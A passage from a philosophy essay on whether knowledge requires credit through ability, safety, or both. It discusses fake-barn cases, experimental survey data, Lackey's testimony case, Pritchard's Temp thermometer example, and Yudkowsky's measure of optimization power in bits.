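Carter, in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, questions whether Henry's success is due to his ability at all. He distinguishes the fact that Henry has a true belief from the fact that the belief he has is true. Carter grants that the first is due mainly to Henry's eyesight, but he thinks knowledge requires the second to be due to ability too. His example is a skilled golfer who hits a ball into the hole from 300 yards. The golfer's skill explains why the ball came down near the flag, but luck with the wind and the bounce explains why it went in. Carter's rule is that a success is not mainly due to an ability if the attempt fails in most nearby worlds where the ability contributes exactly the same things.

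Carter's rule gives the right answer about the golfer, but his luck is like that of the archer in the two-gusts case, because wind and bounce steered the ball after he hit it. Nothing steers Henry's belief towards the truth after he looks, so the pianist is a better test of the rule. If the walls give way in most nearby worlds, the rule implies that her playing well is not mainly due to her skill, which is hard to believe.

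### What people say about such cases

Most of these proposals aim to explain why Henry does not know. Experimenters have asked whether people without philosophical training agree. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues (2014), in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, found that members of the public still attributed knowledge in fake-barn cases, though less readily than in ordinary cases. Older people were less likely to do so, but *Further insights on fake barn cases and intuition variation* reports that later studies failed to reproduce this difference.

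Colaço and colleagues also found that adding more fakes did not make people less willing to attribute knowledge. This suggests that people were not simply estimating Henry's chance of being fooled. The finding is weaker evidence against the safety condition, because a single façade may be enough to make an error a close possibility.

In *Knowledge and Luck* (2014), Turri, Blouw and Buckwalter tested several kinds of luck separately. They randomly assigned 813 people to read one of seven stories about Emma, who buys a stone from a diamond display and puts it in her pocket. The participants then said whether she knew, as she left the shop, that there was a diamond in her pocket.

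| What happens in the story | Said that Emma knows |
|---|---|
| She buys a diamond and leaves | 90% |
| She buys a diamond, and a thief tries to steal it but fails | 83% |
| A thief steals her diamond, and someone slips another into her pocket | 55% |
| A thief steals her diamond, but her grandmother had sewn one into the pocket long ago | 39% |
| She buys a fake, a thief steals it, and someone slips a diamond into her pocket | 38% |
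| She buys a fake and a thief steals it, but her grandmother had sewn a diamond into the pocket | 19% |
| She buys a fake and leaves | 12% |

A theft that could easily have succeeded made little difference (the drop from 90% to 83% was not statistically significant), while a successful theft made a large one. Turri and colleagues conclude that people care about luck that changes the explanation of why a belief is true, and hardly at all about luck that could have changed it but didn't. This is roughly the difference between intervening and environmental luck.

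In their second experiment, which was closer to the barn case, 135 participants read about Darrel, an ecologist who sees a red speckled ground squirrel through binoculars. When the story mentioned no other animals, 81% said that he knew there was such a squirrel in the area. When prairie dogs with the same markings had been trying to invade the area, 67% said so. Only 16% said so when he was actually looking at a prairie dog. The difference between 81% and 67% was again not statistically significant, but only 98 people had read those two versions, too few to detect a modest effect reliably.

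The three researchers published these findings in a 2015 journal article. In 2017 Turri reported on a harder version, in which a person mistakes several fakes for the real thing before reaching a genuine one. People still tended to say the person knew.

A much larger study did find an effect of the fakes. In *Registered Replication Report*, Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) repeated the squirrel experiment with more than 4,700 people in 19 countries and regions, and added a barn story and a diamond story. Each participant read all three stories, one in each of three versions, and rated from 0 to 100 whether the character knew. The researchers counted ratings of 60 or more as attributing knowledge and 40 or less as denying it.

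| Story | Real object, no fakes mentioned | Real object among fakes | Fake object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Barn | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Diamond | 35% | 18% | 10% |

The presence of fakes lowered the figure by 11 to 17 percentage points, depending on the story. The drop for the squirrel story was about the same as in the original experiment, which had been too small to establish it. Hall and colleagues excluded nearly half of the 9,440 people who completed the survey, mostly for answering at least one comprehension question wrongly, so the remaining participants may have been unusually careful readers.

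People divided equally over whether the character in the barn story knew. Most ratings were near one end of the scale or the other, so people had fairly definite opinions and disagreed. This is to be expected if Goldman is right that people have different alternatives in mind when they judge the case, but the study did not test his explanation.

Answers also differed greatly between stories. Even when the diamond story mentioned no fakes, only 35% said that its character knew, a smaller share than said the same of the man looking at a real barn among façades. Hall and colleagues suggest that people may have been responding to features of the characters unrelated to luck. A single percentage for a barn story is therefore not very informative, and it is better to compare versions of the same story.

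These results are more favourable to Sosa than to Pritchard on the barn case, since many people say that someone in Henry's position knows. But they don't support Sosa's theory in general. In the experiment by Turri and colleagues, 55% said that Emma still knew after a thief had taken her diamond and someone had replaced it. By then her competence no longer explained why her belief was true, so both Sosa and Pritchard would deny that she knew. In the larger study, about one person in five attributed knowledge to a man whose belief was false because he was looking at a fake barn. Some participants may have been using "knows" loosely, to mean that he was sure.

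Pritchard uses the judgement that Henry doesn't know as evidence against strong virtue epistemology. That evidence is weaker if half of those asked don't share the judgement, although a majority opinion among untrained readers doesn't decide what knowledge is. Pritchard can also appeal to Lottie's lottery ticket. Her reasoning from the odds seems to explain why she was right, so strong virtue epistemologists would apparently have to say that she knew, which most philosophers deny.

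## A visitor who asks for directions, and how much credit knowledge requires

Henry and Lottie both used an ability and were right, yet many philosophers deny that they know. In Jennifer Lackey's best-known case against strong virtue epistemology, by contrast, a man does seem to know something, although his own ability had little to do with his being right.

### Morris asks the way

Morris has just arrived at the railway station in Chicago and wants to find the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult who walks past. She happens to have lived in Chicago all her life and knows the city extremely well. She tells him that the tower is two blocks east of the station, and he believes her without hesitation.

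Lackey published the case in 2007 and defended it against the first replies in *Knowledge and credit* (Lackey, 2008). She argues against the view that anyone who knows something deserves credit for being right about it, where deserving credit means succeeding because of one's own ability. She thinks Morris clearly knows where the tower is, but he is right because of the passer-by's ability and not his own.

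Wayne Riggs replies that Morris doesn't know, because it is terrible practice to accept whatever a random stranger says. But Lackey's Morris is not that gullible. He would not have believed someone who was obviously drunk or who said the tower was in France, and he has some idea of how people behave when a stranger asks for directions. Lackey agrees that he would not know without these minimal abilities. But they explain only why he avoided absurd answers, not why he got the right one.

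John Greco replies that Morris does deserve credit, because he can tell good testimony from bad. Lackey doubts that he can do this well enough. A liar, or a resident with no sense of direction, would have looked just like the woman he asked. If knowledge required the ability to spot such people, we would know much less than we think. We could not learn from the woman in the next seat on a plane that she is a nurse named Amanda, and small children would learn very little from their teachers.

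Lackey then argues that no standard of credit gives the right results. She uses a driver in the same position as Henry, so we can state her dilemma with him:

1. On the view she is attacking, a person who knows something deserves credit for being right about it, and a person who is right only by luck does not.
2. Morris knows where the tower is, so he must deserve credit.
3. Henry doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, and the view has to explain this by denying him credit.
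4. Henry's ability does more to explain why he is right than Morris's ability does. Henry has good eyesight and sees the barn for himself, while Morris merely picks a sober-looking adult.
5. A standard strict enough to deny Henry credit therefore denies it to Morris too, and a standard loose enough to give Morris credit also gives it to Henry.

One might object that Chicago is a better place for asking for directions than Henry's district is for spotting barns. Lackey agrees, but points out that neither man can take credit for this difference.

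The third step is the weakest, because Sosa and about half of the people in the largest survey would say that Henry knows. But Lackey has other cases that do not depend on Henry.

### Sparks, elephants and salience

Greco's theory was one of Lackey's main targets. He set it out in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* (Greco, 2004) and developed it in *Achieving Knowledge* (2010). The theory starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's work on blame. When we blame a woman's negligence for a fire, we mean that her negligence is a *salient* part of the explanation, one that stands out from the other causes, and not that it caused the fire by itself.

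Salience depends partly on what is normal. Sparks may explain a fire in a car but not in a welding shop, where sparks fly all day. If a white elephant walks into a room and people panic, the elephant explains the panic, although a room full of animal trainers might have stayed calm. Salience also depends on our interests. When crime fell in New York, the police credited good policing, the mayor credited his social policy, and his opponents credited the economy.

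According to Greco, a person knows something only if their reliable cognitive abilities are an important part of the explanation for their true belief. He thinks ability is normally salient in that explanation because people depend on one another for information and need to know who is a good source. But something unusual about the case can be salient instead. To explain why Roddy is right, we have to mention the hidden sheep. Greco says the same about Bertrand Russell's example of a man who reads the correct time from a watch that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier.

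A cause can be salient in this sense even if nobody has noticed it. Greco imagines a visitor who has never heard of lotteries. The visitor watches many people buy slips of paper, glance at them and throw them away, and he correctly predicts that the next person will do the same. Greco denies that the visitor knows this, because a good explanation of why he is right would have to include the lottery.

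Greco treats lottery tickets like Lottie's in a similar way. If someone believes before the draw that her ticket will lose, chance then determines whether she is right. Someone who reads the result in a newspaper forms her belief after the draw has settled the facts. But Lottie also formed her belief after the draw, so the order of events does not distinguish her from the newspaper reader. Greco would have to rely on his other suggestion, that the very idea of a lottery makes chance salient.

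It is hard to see how Morris passes Greco's test. If someone asked why Morris was right about the tower, the obvious answer would be that he had asked somebody who knew. The appropriate answer may change with our interests. A friend surprised that Morris had found his way might credit his good sense in asking. Greco accepts that the interests of the people talking can affect whether it is correct to say that someone knows. In one of his examples, a gambler tells his wife that he knew a horse would win, and she denies it because he nearly lost the rent money. Greco tends to agree with her, but thinks the same claim might be correct among other gamblers. It is harder to accept that interests matter in this way for Morris, who seems to know where the tower is whether or not anyone is interested in the passer-by.

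Greco also suggests that people lose credit if something strange happens in how they come to be right, given the evidence they have. A strange coincidence in how they get the evidence does no harm, as when a chance event reminds a detective of a neglected clue. Under this rule Morris keeps his credit, since his only luck was in meeting a good informant. Henry seems to keep his too, since he was lucky only in which building he looked at. Greco therefore excludes Henry for a separate reason, which is that his eyesight is not reliable for barns in that district. Pritchard's pianist example was an objection to that kind of reply.

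Greco admits that his account of salience is partial. He sometimes requires ability to be an important part of the explanation and sometimes suggests that it may have to be the most important part. Morris clearly fails the stricter requirement, but Greco doesn't say how important ability must be to meet the looser one.

### Credit for an assisted goal

Sosa replies that partial credit is enough for knowledge. He compares someone who learns from testimony to a quarterback, the player who throws the passes in American football. A quarterback who throws a touchdown pass deserves some of the credit, but the success also depends on the whole team's competence.

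A goal in ordinary football is an even closer comparison, because Morris receives information as a player receives a pass. Suppose Ana dribbles past three defenders and the goalkeeper, then rolls the ball across the empty goal to Beth, who kicks it in from a yard out. Ana contributed more to the goal, but Beth scored it by kicking the ball where she meant to. If the pass had instead bounced in off Beth's back while she wasn't looking, the goal would still have counted, but her skill would have contributed nothing to it.

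*Two problems of easy credit* (Riggs, 2008) distinguishes credit as praise from credit as *attributability*, meaning that the success is the person's own doing. Beth's easy goal is attributable to her even though it deserves little praise. Morris's true belief might likewise be attributable to him, although anyone could have asked for directions.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Morris did too little work, but it doesn't explain what makes a success attributable. According to Lackey, Riggs thinks a person deserves credit for a true belief when it is neither lucky nor accidental. If so, we have to decide whether the belief was lucky before we can decide who deserves credit, so credit can't explain what is wrong with luck.

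Lackey agrees that people can share credit, as when two birdwatchers combine what they know to identify a golden eagle, but she denies that Morris, the visitor, is like a member of a team. She compares him to a quarterback who knows not to throw to his opponents or the crowd, but has no idea that the player who catches his pass is well placed. This comparison wrongly makes Morris the passer, since he receives the information. Beth, who scores from a pass, deserves some credit for her goal even if she had no say in who passed to her.

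Sosa requires that the person's competence explain, at least in part, why the belief is true. By this standard, Roddy deserves no credit, while Henry deserves some. An advantage of requiring only some credit is that Sosa can't be accused of choosing the threshold to fit the cases.

Lackey objects that this threshold is too low. In one of her cases, Nolan sees what look like two sheep in a field. One is a sheep, but the other is a goat that the farmer has dressed as a sheep. A second real sheep is hidden behind a rock. Nolan is right that there are two sheep in the field, partly because he saw one of them, but he doesn't know that there are two.

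Sosa might reply that Nolan gets full credit for part of the truth, whereas Morris gets part of the credit for the whole truth. Lackey doubts that this distinction is clear enough to help. Suppose you recognise a bird as a hawk, and an expert tells you it is a Harris's hawk. You seem to deserve full credit for the "hawk" part and none for the rest, yet you know that the bird is a Harris's hawk.

The question of parts doesn't arise in her next case. Isabella spends three days on a long mathematical proof. After the first day, her roommate Catherine removes a negation sign from one step as a joke. After the second day, Catherine adds one to a step. The changes happen to cancel out, and Isabella, who notices neither, reaches a true conclusion. She doesn't know it is true, although she would never have reached it without days of careful and competent work.

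Isabella's case shows why no amount of credit can serve as the threshold. Suppose we could measure how much of a person's success was due to their own ability, on a scale from 0 to 100. Isabella might score 70 and Morris 5. Morris knows and Isabella doesn't, but any threshold low enough to include Morris would also include Isabella.

### Contributing in the right way

By 2012, Greco required that a person's ability contribute in the right way to their being correct, whereas he had earlier asked how much it contributed. The right way is roughly one that would regularly give people the information they need. This distinguishes Morris from Isabella without measuring how much either contributed, because asking a local for directions usually works, while even a skilled writer will usually fail to produce a correct proof if a roommate tampers with it.

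It is less clear how the new requirement applies to Henry. Greco still relies on the claim that Henry's eyesight is unreliable in that district. Lackey objected in 2007 that it would work perfectly well there for farmers, horses and trees. It is unreliable there only if we count recognising barns as a separate ability. Greco thinks our practical needs determine how narrowly to describe an ability. But philosophers who deny that Henry knows would presumably still deny it if he were driving through on his way to a wedding and had no practical interest in barns.

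Sosa also refined his view in *Knowing Full Well* (2011). The truth of a person's belief must still manifest their own competence, at least in part, but it must also *fully* manifest some competence, which may be a larger one shared with other people. Morris and the passer-by pass this test, because the passer-by knows the way and Morris can understand and sensibly accept what she tells him. Isabella fails it, because neither her own competence nor any she shares with Catherine fully accounts for her success, which also depended on the two jokes happening to cancel out. Beth would have failed a similar test if she had sliced her shot wide and it had gone in off the referee.

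This seems to be the best reply. It does not need a threshold between no credit and full credit, since the hearer must contribute something and the people involved must together account for the whole success. It still relies on manifestation, which Sosa leaves undefined, and still implies that Henry knows.

Lackey had already criticised the idea of a larger, social competence. If Morris had asked someone who always confuses the Sears Tower with the John Hancock building, he would have got the wrong answer, although society would have been just as competent. She concludes that the credit belongs to the passer-by. Her example shows that we shouldn't credit society in general, but we could still credit Morris and the passer-by as a pair, since Morris and a confused passer-by would be less competent together.

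Greco has since moved in a similar direction. In *The Transmission of Knowledge* (2020), he recalls that Lackey's objection first led him to study testimony. He now distinguishes between *generating* knowledge, as when someone sees a thing for themselves, and *transmitting* it from one person to another. When a mother tells her three-year-old son that there is milk in the fridge, she passes on what she knows, and he doesn't have to do the usual work of finding out. Someone buying a used car can't rely on the salesman in this way, and needs evidence that he is honest.

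On this view, transmitting knowledge is a joint action, like passing a ball, and the success belongs to the speaker and hearer together. The idea has some independent support, because people act jointly in many ways unrelated to knowledge. It also fits the case of Morris, who asked for help from someone who meant to give it.

But suppose another visitor overhears the directions. The passer-by doesn't know the eavesdropper is there, so the two are not acting together. Yet the eavesdropper seems to know where the tower is just as well as Morris does. If Greco says the eavesdropper knows through his own ability to judge what he hears, it is unclear why Morris needed joint action. Sosa's version may explain this case better, since two people might share a competence in his sense without cooperating.

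Both philosophers now allow the success to be credited to a pair, not only to the person who knows. Flint likewise applies his definition of optimization to a whole system, whose parts may contribute very unequally. Pritchard can require less of Morris because his separate anti-luck condition excludes Isabella and Henry.

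## A broken thermometer with a hidden helper, and success guaranteed from outside

The safety condition excludes Isabella and Henry regardless of how much their own abilities contributed. This suggests that knowledge could be defined as safe true belief, without requiring ability, and Pritchard once defended a theory of this kind. He now rejects it because a person's beliefs can be safe for reasons that have nothing to do with the person.

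### Temp and the direction of fit

In his main example, a man called Temp judges how warm his room is by reading a thermometer. He has no reason to distrust it, but it is broken, and its readings fluctuate randomly within a range. Somebody hidden in the room controls the thermostat, and whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, this helper makes the room match the reading. If the thermometer shows 19°C, the helper brings the room to 19°C, so Temp's belief about the temperature is correct.

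Temp doesn't seem to know the temperature. Yet his belief is safe, because the helper would have matched the room to any other reading. This assumes that the helper is dependable. If he could easily have dozed off, Temp's belief would be unsafe, and the case would add nothing to the earlier ones. The belief is also sensitive, since the helper would not have left Temp believing it was 19°C if the room had been at another temperature. Mathema's broken calculator also gave random answers, but nobody could change arithmetic to match them.

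According to Pritchard, Temp's beliefs have the wrong *direction of fit* with the facts. When a thermometer works, the temperature of the room determines the reading, and the reading determines what people believe. In Temp's room, the reading comes first, and the helper changes the temperature to match it.

The safety condition doesn't distinguish these two arrangements, because it requires only that belief and fact agree in nearby cases, and Temp's beliefs match the actual temperatures perfectly in both. Pritchard concludes that no condition of this form, however refined, could rule out Temp's beliefs as knowledge. The beliefs are reliably correct because of the room, the thermometer and the helper together, not because of Temp's abilities.

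Pritchard adds a case from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in which a man has a brain lesion that causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion. He can't be wrong, since only people with the lesion form the belief in this way. But he doesn't know that he has a lesion.

The man with the lesion lacks an ability. The direction of fit can't be the problem, because the lesion causes the belief, as a barn causes the belief that there is a barn. But Pritchard requires an ability to fit with the person's other ways of forming beliefs, and the lesion just puts a belief into the man's head. Carter discusses a similar case in which a thermometer implants correct beliefs about the temperature in a man's mind. He says this man is no more exercising an ability than if a demon struck him with lightning every 25 December.

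People can have abilities they can't explain. Epistemologists often discuss a chicken-sexer who reliably tells male chicks from female ones without knowing how she does it. They disagree about whether she knows the chicks' sex, because some think that knowledge requires reasons the knower can reflect on. But both sides agree that she is using an ability. Pritchard points out that the example is believable because her ability works together with her other ways of forming beliefs. It would be much less convincing if she judged two chicks to be of different sexes even though they looked exactly alike to her.

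### Two conditions that come apart

With Temp and Henry, Pritchard can argue that a theory of knowledge needs two separate conditions:

1. A person who knows something has a belief that is safe.
2. A person who knows something is right through ability.
3. A belief can be safe without being a success through ability, as Temp's is.
4. A belief can be a success through ability without being safe, as Henry's is.
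5. Neither condition can therefore do the work of the other, and the theory needs both.

Carter calls the third and fourth steps together the independence thesis. The thesis doesn't establish the conclusion without the first two steps, and Sosa, who thinks Henry knows, would reject the first. The Temp example is a problem only for people who hope to account for knowledge with safety alone.

In his later work, Pritchard supports the fourth step with two imaginary people. They are physical duplicates with the same history and the same kind of normal surroundings, and they are now looking at the same kind of thing. The only difference is that one of them could easily have formed a false belief on the same basis. Pritchard says that nobody thinks such unrealised possibilities affect whether a person's ability shows in what they do. If so, the duplicates show the same ability, though only one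 has a safe belief. But Carter's rule about the golfer makes credit depend on what happens in nearby worlds, so this premise is more controversial than Pritchard suggests.

Pritchard also uses his two conditions to answer Lackey's dilemma about Henry and Morris, the visitor who asked for directions. Strong virtue epistemologists have only a standard of ability to adjust, and if they set it low enough to count Morris as knowing, they have to count Henry as knowing too. Pritchard can set the standard low enough for Morris because his safety condition rules out Henry.

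He is not persuaded by the comparison between Morris and a footballer who scores an easy goal from a brilliant pass. He says the important fact is that Morris mostly took the passer-by's word for it, not merely that she helped him. A person who follows a street sign in a city also relies on other people's skill, but has many independent reasons to trust street signs.

### Anti-luck virtue epistemology

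Pritchard defines knowledge as follows. A person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. S has a safe true belief that P;
2. this belief is the product of S's relevant cognitive abilities, so that S's safe success is creditable to S's cognitive agency to a significant degree.

"Significant" is weaker than "primary". Most of the credit for Morris's true belief belongs to the passer-by, but Pritchard thinks Morris's own good sense made a significant contribution.

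| Case | Safe | Significantly due to ability | Knowledge, according to Pritchard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and the real barn | no | yes | no |
| Lottie and her losing ticket | no | yes | no |
| Temp and the broken thermometer | yes | no | no |
| The man with the lesion | yes | no | no |
| Morris and the directions | yes | yes | yes |

In *Purifying impure virtue epistemology*, Broncano-Berrocal (2017) distinguishes two readings of the second condition. On the weaker reading, the belief must be safe, and ability must partly explain why it is true. On the stronger reading, which he thinks Pritchard intends, ability must partly explain why the belief is *safe*. The stronger reading resembles Turri's later proposal, which seemed to exclude most ordinary visual knowledge. But Pritchard requires only a partial explanation, and Henry's eyesight does partly explain why he could not easily be mistaken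 in ordinary countryside.

When Pritchard replaced luck with risk, he kept this structure and his verdict on Temp. If a helpful demon arranged the world so that somebody's beliefs about a subject were always true, those beliefs would be safe but wouldn't be knowledge.

Pritchard thinks that talking about risk makes it harder to accept Sosa's view that Henry knows. We usually call people lucky after things have turned out well, whereas we assess risk beforehand, and we care about bad luck mostly because we care about risk. Henry's risk of error is as high as Roddy's, so Pritchard asks how that risk can be a reason to deny Roddy knowledge but not Henry. This is a fair challenge to someone who denies Roddy knowledge because of the risk, but Sosa does so because Roddy's success doesn't manifest his competence. Sosa can therefore consistently say that the risk was equal and that only Henry succeeded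 through competence.

The two conditions also help explain how new information can undermine a claim to knowledge. Pritchard (2016), in *Anti-luck virtue epistemology and epistemic defeat*, says that some of this information reveals a serious risk of error, and some reveals that the person's safe success was not suitably related to their ability. Henry would learn of such a risk if somebody told him about the façades. If Temp learned the whole truth about the thermometer and the helper, he would discover no such risk, but he would see that he hadn't known the temperature. He could then keep reading the broken thermometer and know the temperature, because he would understand why the readings were right.

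### Craig's good informants

Broncano-Berrocal complains that Pritchard added one of his theory's two conditions just to get the cases right. He makes the same complaint against Kelp (2013), who defends a different theory with two conditions in *Knowledge*. He considers the reply that theories of knowledge have always developed this way, since a philosopher who had defined knowledge as belief would add truth after noticing that some beliefs are false. He finds this reply inadequate, and Pritchard and Kelp both accept that they should explain why knowledge has two parts.

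Pritchard's explanation starts from an idea in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) by the philosopher Edward Craig. Craig imagines a society that has no concept of knowledge and asks why its members might want one. He answers that they need to pick out good informants, people who can tell them the truth about things that interest them. In Pritchard's example, John lives on a hill and can see what happens in the valley, so a word that marks him as a good person to ask would be useful.

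At first people would apply this word only to others and worry only about actual obstacles, such as fog on John's hill. Later they would also apply it to themselves and consider errors that could easily have happened but didn't. Craig calls this process objectification, and it would leave them with something like our concept of knowledge.

Virtue epistemologists often cite this story to support their view, since a good informant seems to be someone with a reliable ability. But Pritchard distinguishes an informant who has a reliable ability from one we can rely on. Suppose a man wrongly believes that he is clairvoyant. His powerful wife wants him to keep this belief, so she fixes horse races to come out as he predicts. Like Temp's helper, she changes the facts to match the belief. Anyone who knows about this can rely on what the man says about tomorrow's race, although he has no ability to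 predict races.

Pritchard's example of the opposite case is a man who is good at recognising barns. A normally trustworthy person has told us, falsely, that the man is surrounded by barn façades, so we can't rely on him even though his ability is reliable. Pritchard thinks that a concept that grew out of the search for good informants would come to require both ability and freedom from luck.

The barn example doesn't quite fit this purpose. It contains no façades, so the man's belief is safe and he presumably knows, even though we can't rely on him. An example with real façades would have been better. The clairvoyant is a more serious problem, because somebody who wants to bet on the race and knows about the wife has no practical reason not to treat the clairvoyant as a good informant. So Craig's story alone doesn't explain why the concept of knowledge should also require an ability.

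Kelp rejects Pritchard's argument from Craig and suggests that the purpose of the concept of knowledge is instead to mark when someone is entitled to stop inquiring into a question. Suppose a woman looks at a surface and takes it to be red. If we learn that most of the red-looking surfaces nearby are not red, we will no longer think she is entitled to stop inquiring about its colour. The same is true if we learn that she is red-green colour-blind, even if the surface could not have been any other colour. This seems to explain the ability demand better. The clairvoyant's wife may entitle *us* to stop inquiring about the race, but the clairvoyant, who knows nothing of what she does, is not entitled to stop.

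### Temp and Morris compared

Kelp agrees that Temp doesn't know, but argues that Pritchard's theory implies that he does. Pritchard had explained Morris's contribution by saying that he asks a person, not a lamp-post or a dog, and would have rejected an obviously false answer. Kelp replies that Temp likewise consulted a thermometer. We can suppose that he would have ignored one labelled as out of order and would not have believed a reading of minus twenty. So if Morris's contribution is significant, Temp's seems to be too.

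Kelp sometimes describes the helper as adjusting the reading to match the room, rather than the room to match the reading. This difference affects the judgement about the case, because a helper who copies the true temperature onto the dial is rather like a strange component of a working thermometer. It doesn't affect Kelp's objection, which is about how much Temp himself does. Temp does exactly as much as someone who learns the temperature from an ordinary thermometer, so the amount he does can't be what keeps him from knowing it.

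Hudson, in *Saving Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (2014), agrees with Kelp that Pritchard should say that Temp knows, and finds weaknesses in three arguments Pritchard gives for denying it. If Pritchard still wants to deny it, Hudson recommends adopting a "true description" requirement, while granting that it is controversial. If it meant that people must be able to describe correctly how they get their answers, it would exclude Temp, who thinks his thermometer works. But it might also exclude many people who have false ideas about how eyesight works and still know what they see.

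Pritchard could also reply by requiring that ability partly explain why the belief is safe. Morris's good sense helps keep him from error, since a careless visitor might have asked a drunk, but Temp's makes no difference, because the helper would have made even a careless man right.

This reply works for the original case, but a small change defeats it. Suppose a second broken thermometer, clearly labelled as out of order, hangs beside the first, and the helper ignores it. A careless man could easily have read the second thermometer and formed a false belief. Temp ignores it because of the label, so his good sense now partly explains why his belief is safe. He still doesn't know the temperature, because the helper is still adjusting the room to match the thermometer he reads.

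A requirement about how much someone's ability contributes doesn't seem able to guarantee that the facts determine the belief. *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology* (Broncano-Berrocal, 2014) likewise argues that Pritchard's ability condition fails to secure the right direction of fit, though Pritchard adopted it for that purpose.

Kelp's solution combines the safety condition with Sosa's idea of manifestation, so that knowledge is safe, apt belief. In Sosa's terms, Temp has the seat and shape of a competence to read thermometers, but his true belief doesn't manifest that competence because a suitable situation includes a working thermometer. Morris is in a suitable situation, since the passer-by isn't trying to deceive him, and the safety condition excludes Henry. This gets all three cases right, even with the second thermometer added. But it depends on requiring a working thermometer.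 If a suitable situation only required readings that matched the room's temperature, Temp's belief would count as knowledge.

### Whether safety already brings in ability

Safety conditions also face a difficulty that Kelp takes from Sosa. A man sitting at his desk believes that he is sitting there, but he could easily have been in bed, dreaming it. His belief therefore looks unsafe, but surely he knows where he is. Kelp answers that we should hold the man's method fixed and identify it with the exercise of his perceptual competence. A sleeping man can't exercise that competence, so what he believes in his dreams doesn't count against what he believes when awake.

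On this account, the safety condition already refers to competence. Wajnerman Paz (2017) goes further in *La problemática de la epistemología anti-suerte*, arguing that any belief that satisfies a properly stated safety condition is also a success through ability. If so, a separate ability condition is unnecessary.

Wajnerman Paz begins by questioning whether Temp really lacks an ability. Temp's success depends on his surroundings, but so does everyone's, since nobody can see without light. It also depends on another person, but so does Morris's. The reading influences the temperature instead of the other way round, but we often learn about an effect from its cause, as when we infer from water's temperature that it is boiling. He concludes that none of these features shows that Temp's success was not due to his ability.

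The water example is less like Temp's case than it looks. Someone who infers that the water is boiling understands that heat makes water boil. Temp thinks the room's temperature determines the reading and doesn't know that the reading determines the room's temperature. The comparison would fit better if he knew about the helper, but then we would probably say that he knew the temperature.

Wajnerman Paz thinks a different case, which he adapts from Alvin Goldman, threatens his view more seriously. In this case, a man believes whatever he wishes were true, and a god makes all his beliefs true. Unlike Temp's helper, who made Temp's evidence trustworthy, the god ignores evidence. The man's beliefs could not easily be false, yet his success does not come from any ability.

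Wajnerman Paz replies that this is not the kind of safety that knowledge requires. Mathema's case showed that we must judge safety relative to the basis on which someone forms a belief. The god's guarantee isn't tied to any particular basis, because the god would make the belief true however the man had reached it.

But if we hold the man's basis fixed, as we did with Mathema's calculator, wishful thinking would not lead him into error in similar circumstances, because the god would make those beliefs true as well. His beliefs therefore pass the test as safety theorists usually state it. To exclude them, we would have to require that they be safe *because of* their basis, which is a stronger condition than that belief and fact agree in nearby cases.

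The generality problem also arises here, because whether a belief counts as safe depends on how we describe its basis. Wajnerman Paz considers identifying the basis with the evidence the person actually uses. A belief could then again be safe without coming from a reliable ability, because a person with an unreliable ability might use a reliable piece of evidence on a particular occasion. He rejects this option but doesn't offer another, so his argument that safety implies ability remains incomplete.

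## A lucky button press, and optimization measured by improbability

If we judged the wishful thinker only by his perfect record of true beliefs, we would take him for an expert. A measure of optimization that depends only on results can mislead us in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, described such a measure in *Optimization* (2008) and developed it the following month in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

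### Counting the outcomes at least as good

Yudkowsky thinks of an optimizer as something that brings about outcomes it prefers and that would otherwise be improbable. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange a Toyota Corolla's atoms would make a car at all, so its designers hit a very small target. We can measure the size of a target in three steps:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes in the system's order of preference.
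2. Find the share of them that are at least as good as the outcome the system reached.
3. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of that share.

The result is the *optimization power* of the outcome in bits, OP(x) = −log₂ P(x or better), where P is the share found in the second step. If a system reaches the second best of eight outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good, so the share is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit halves the share, and 20 bits corresponds to a share of about one in a million.

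### A blind press that scores 20 bits

Suppose a wall has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) buttons, and no two produce equally good outcomes. A woman who knows nothing about the buttons presses one at random and happens to get the best outcome. Another woman has a list of what every button does, looks up the best one and presses it. Measured by improbability, both women score 20 bits of optimization.

The first woman was lucky and the second was competent, but they reached the same outcome, so no method of scoring that one outcome can distinguish them.

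A high score can still be evidence of competence. Yudkowsky describes the score as a measure of how surprised we would be by the outcome if nothing were optimizing. A stranger is about a million times more likely to hit the best button on her first attempt if she has the list than if she is guessing. But her success is not evidence of competence if we saw her shut her eyes. We should also be careful if we noticed her only because she succeeded. If there are as many people as buttons and each person presses one blindly, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them hits the best.

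A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a fairly high score can be evidence that no optimizer was involved. Suppose someone presses the 1,024th best button. This scores 10 bits, and someone pressing at random would do as well only once in 1,024 attempts. But someone with the list who wanted the best outcome would have pressed the best button, so this person was almost certainly guessing.

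### Averaging over what might have happened

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) discusses a way to score actions instead of outcomes. An action's *expected optimization power* is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each is.

For a blind press, every outcome is equally likely. The share of outcomes at least as good as hers, which we can call *u*, is therefore spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Her average score is

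∫₀¹ −log₂ *u* d*u* = (1/ln 2) ∫₀¹ −ln *u* d*u* = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits.

The last integral equals 1, because *u* − *u* ln *u* rises from 0 to 1 over this range. Half of all blind presses score less than 1 bit, and the rare high scores raise the average to 1.44 bits. The woman with the list averages 20 bits, so the average distinguishes her from the lucky guesser.

A blind press averages more than zero because scores can't be negative. Yudkowsky also suggests scoring a plan by comparing its expected value with that of every other possible plan. To someone who knows nothing about the buttons, every press has the same expected value, so all the other plans are at least as good as hers and she scores exactly zero. The plan of the woman with the list is better than any other, so it still scores 20 bits.

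Both methods depend on whose probabilities we use. An observer who doesn't know what the buttons do would see no difference between the two women's plans. As Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization*, we will underestimate a mind better informed than we are, and the main sign of our mistake will be that it keeps doing better than we expected.

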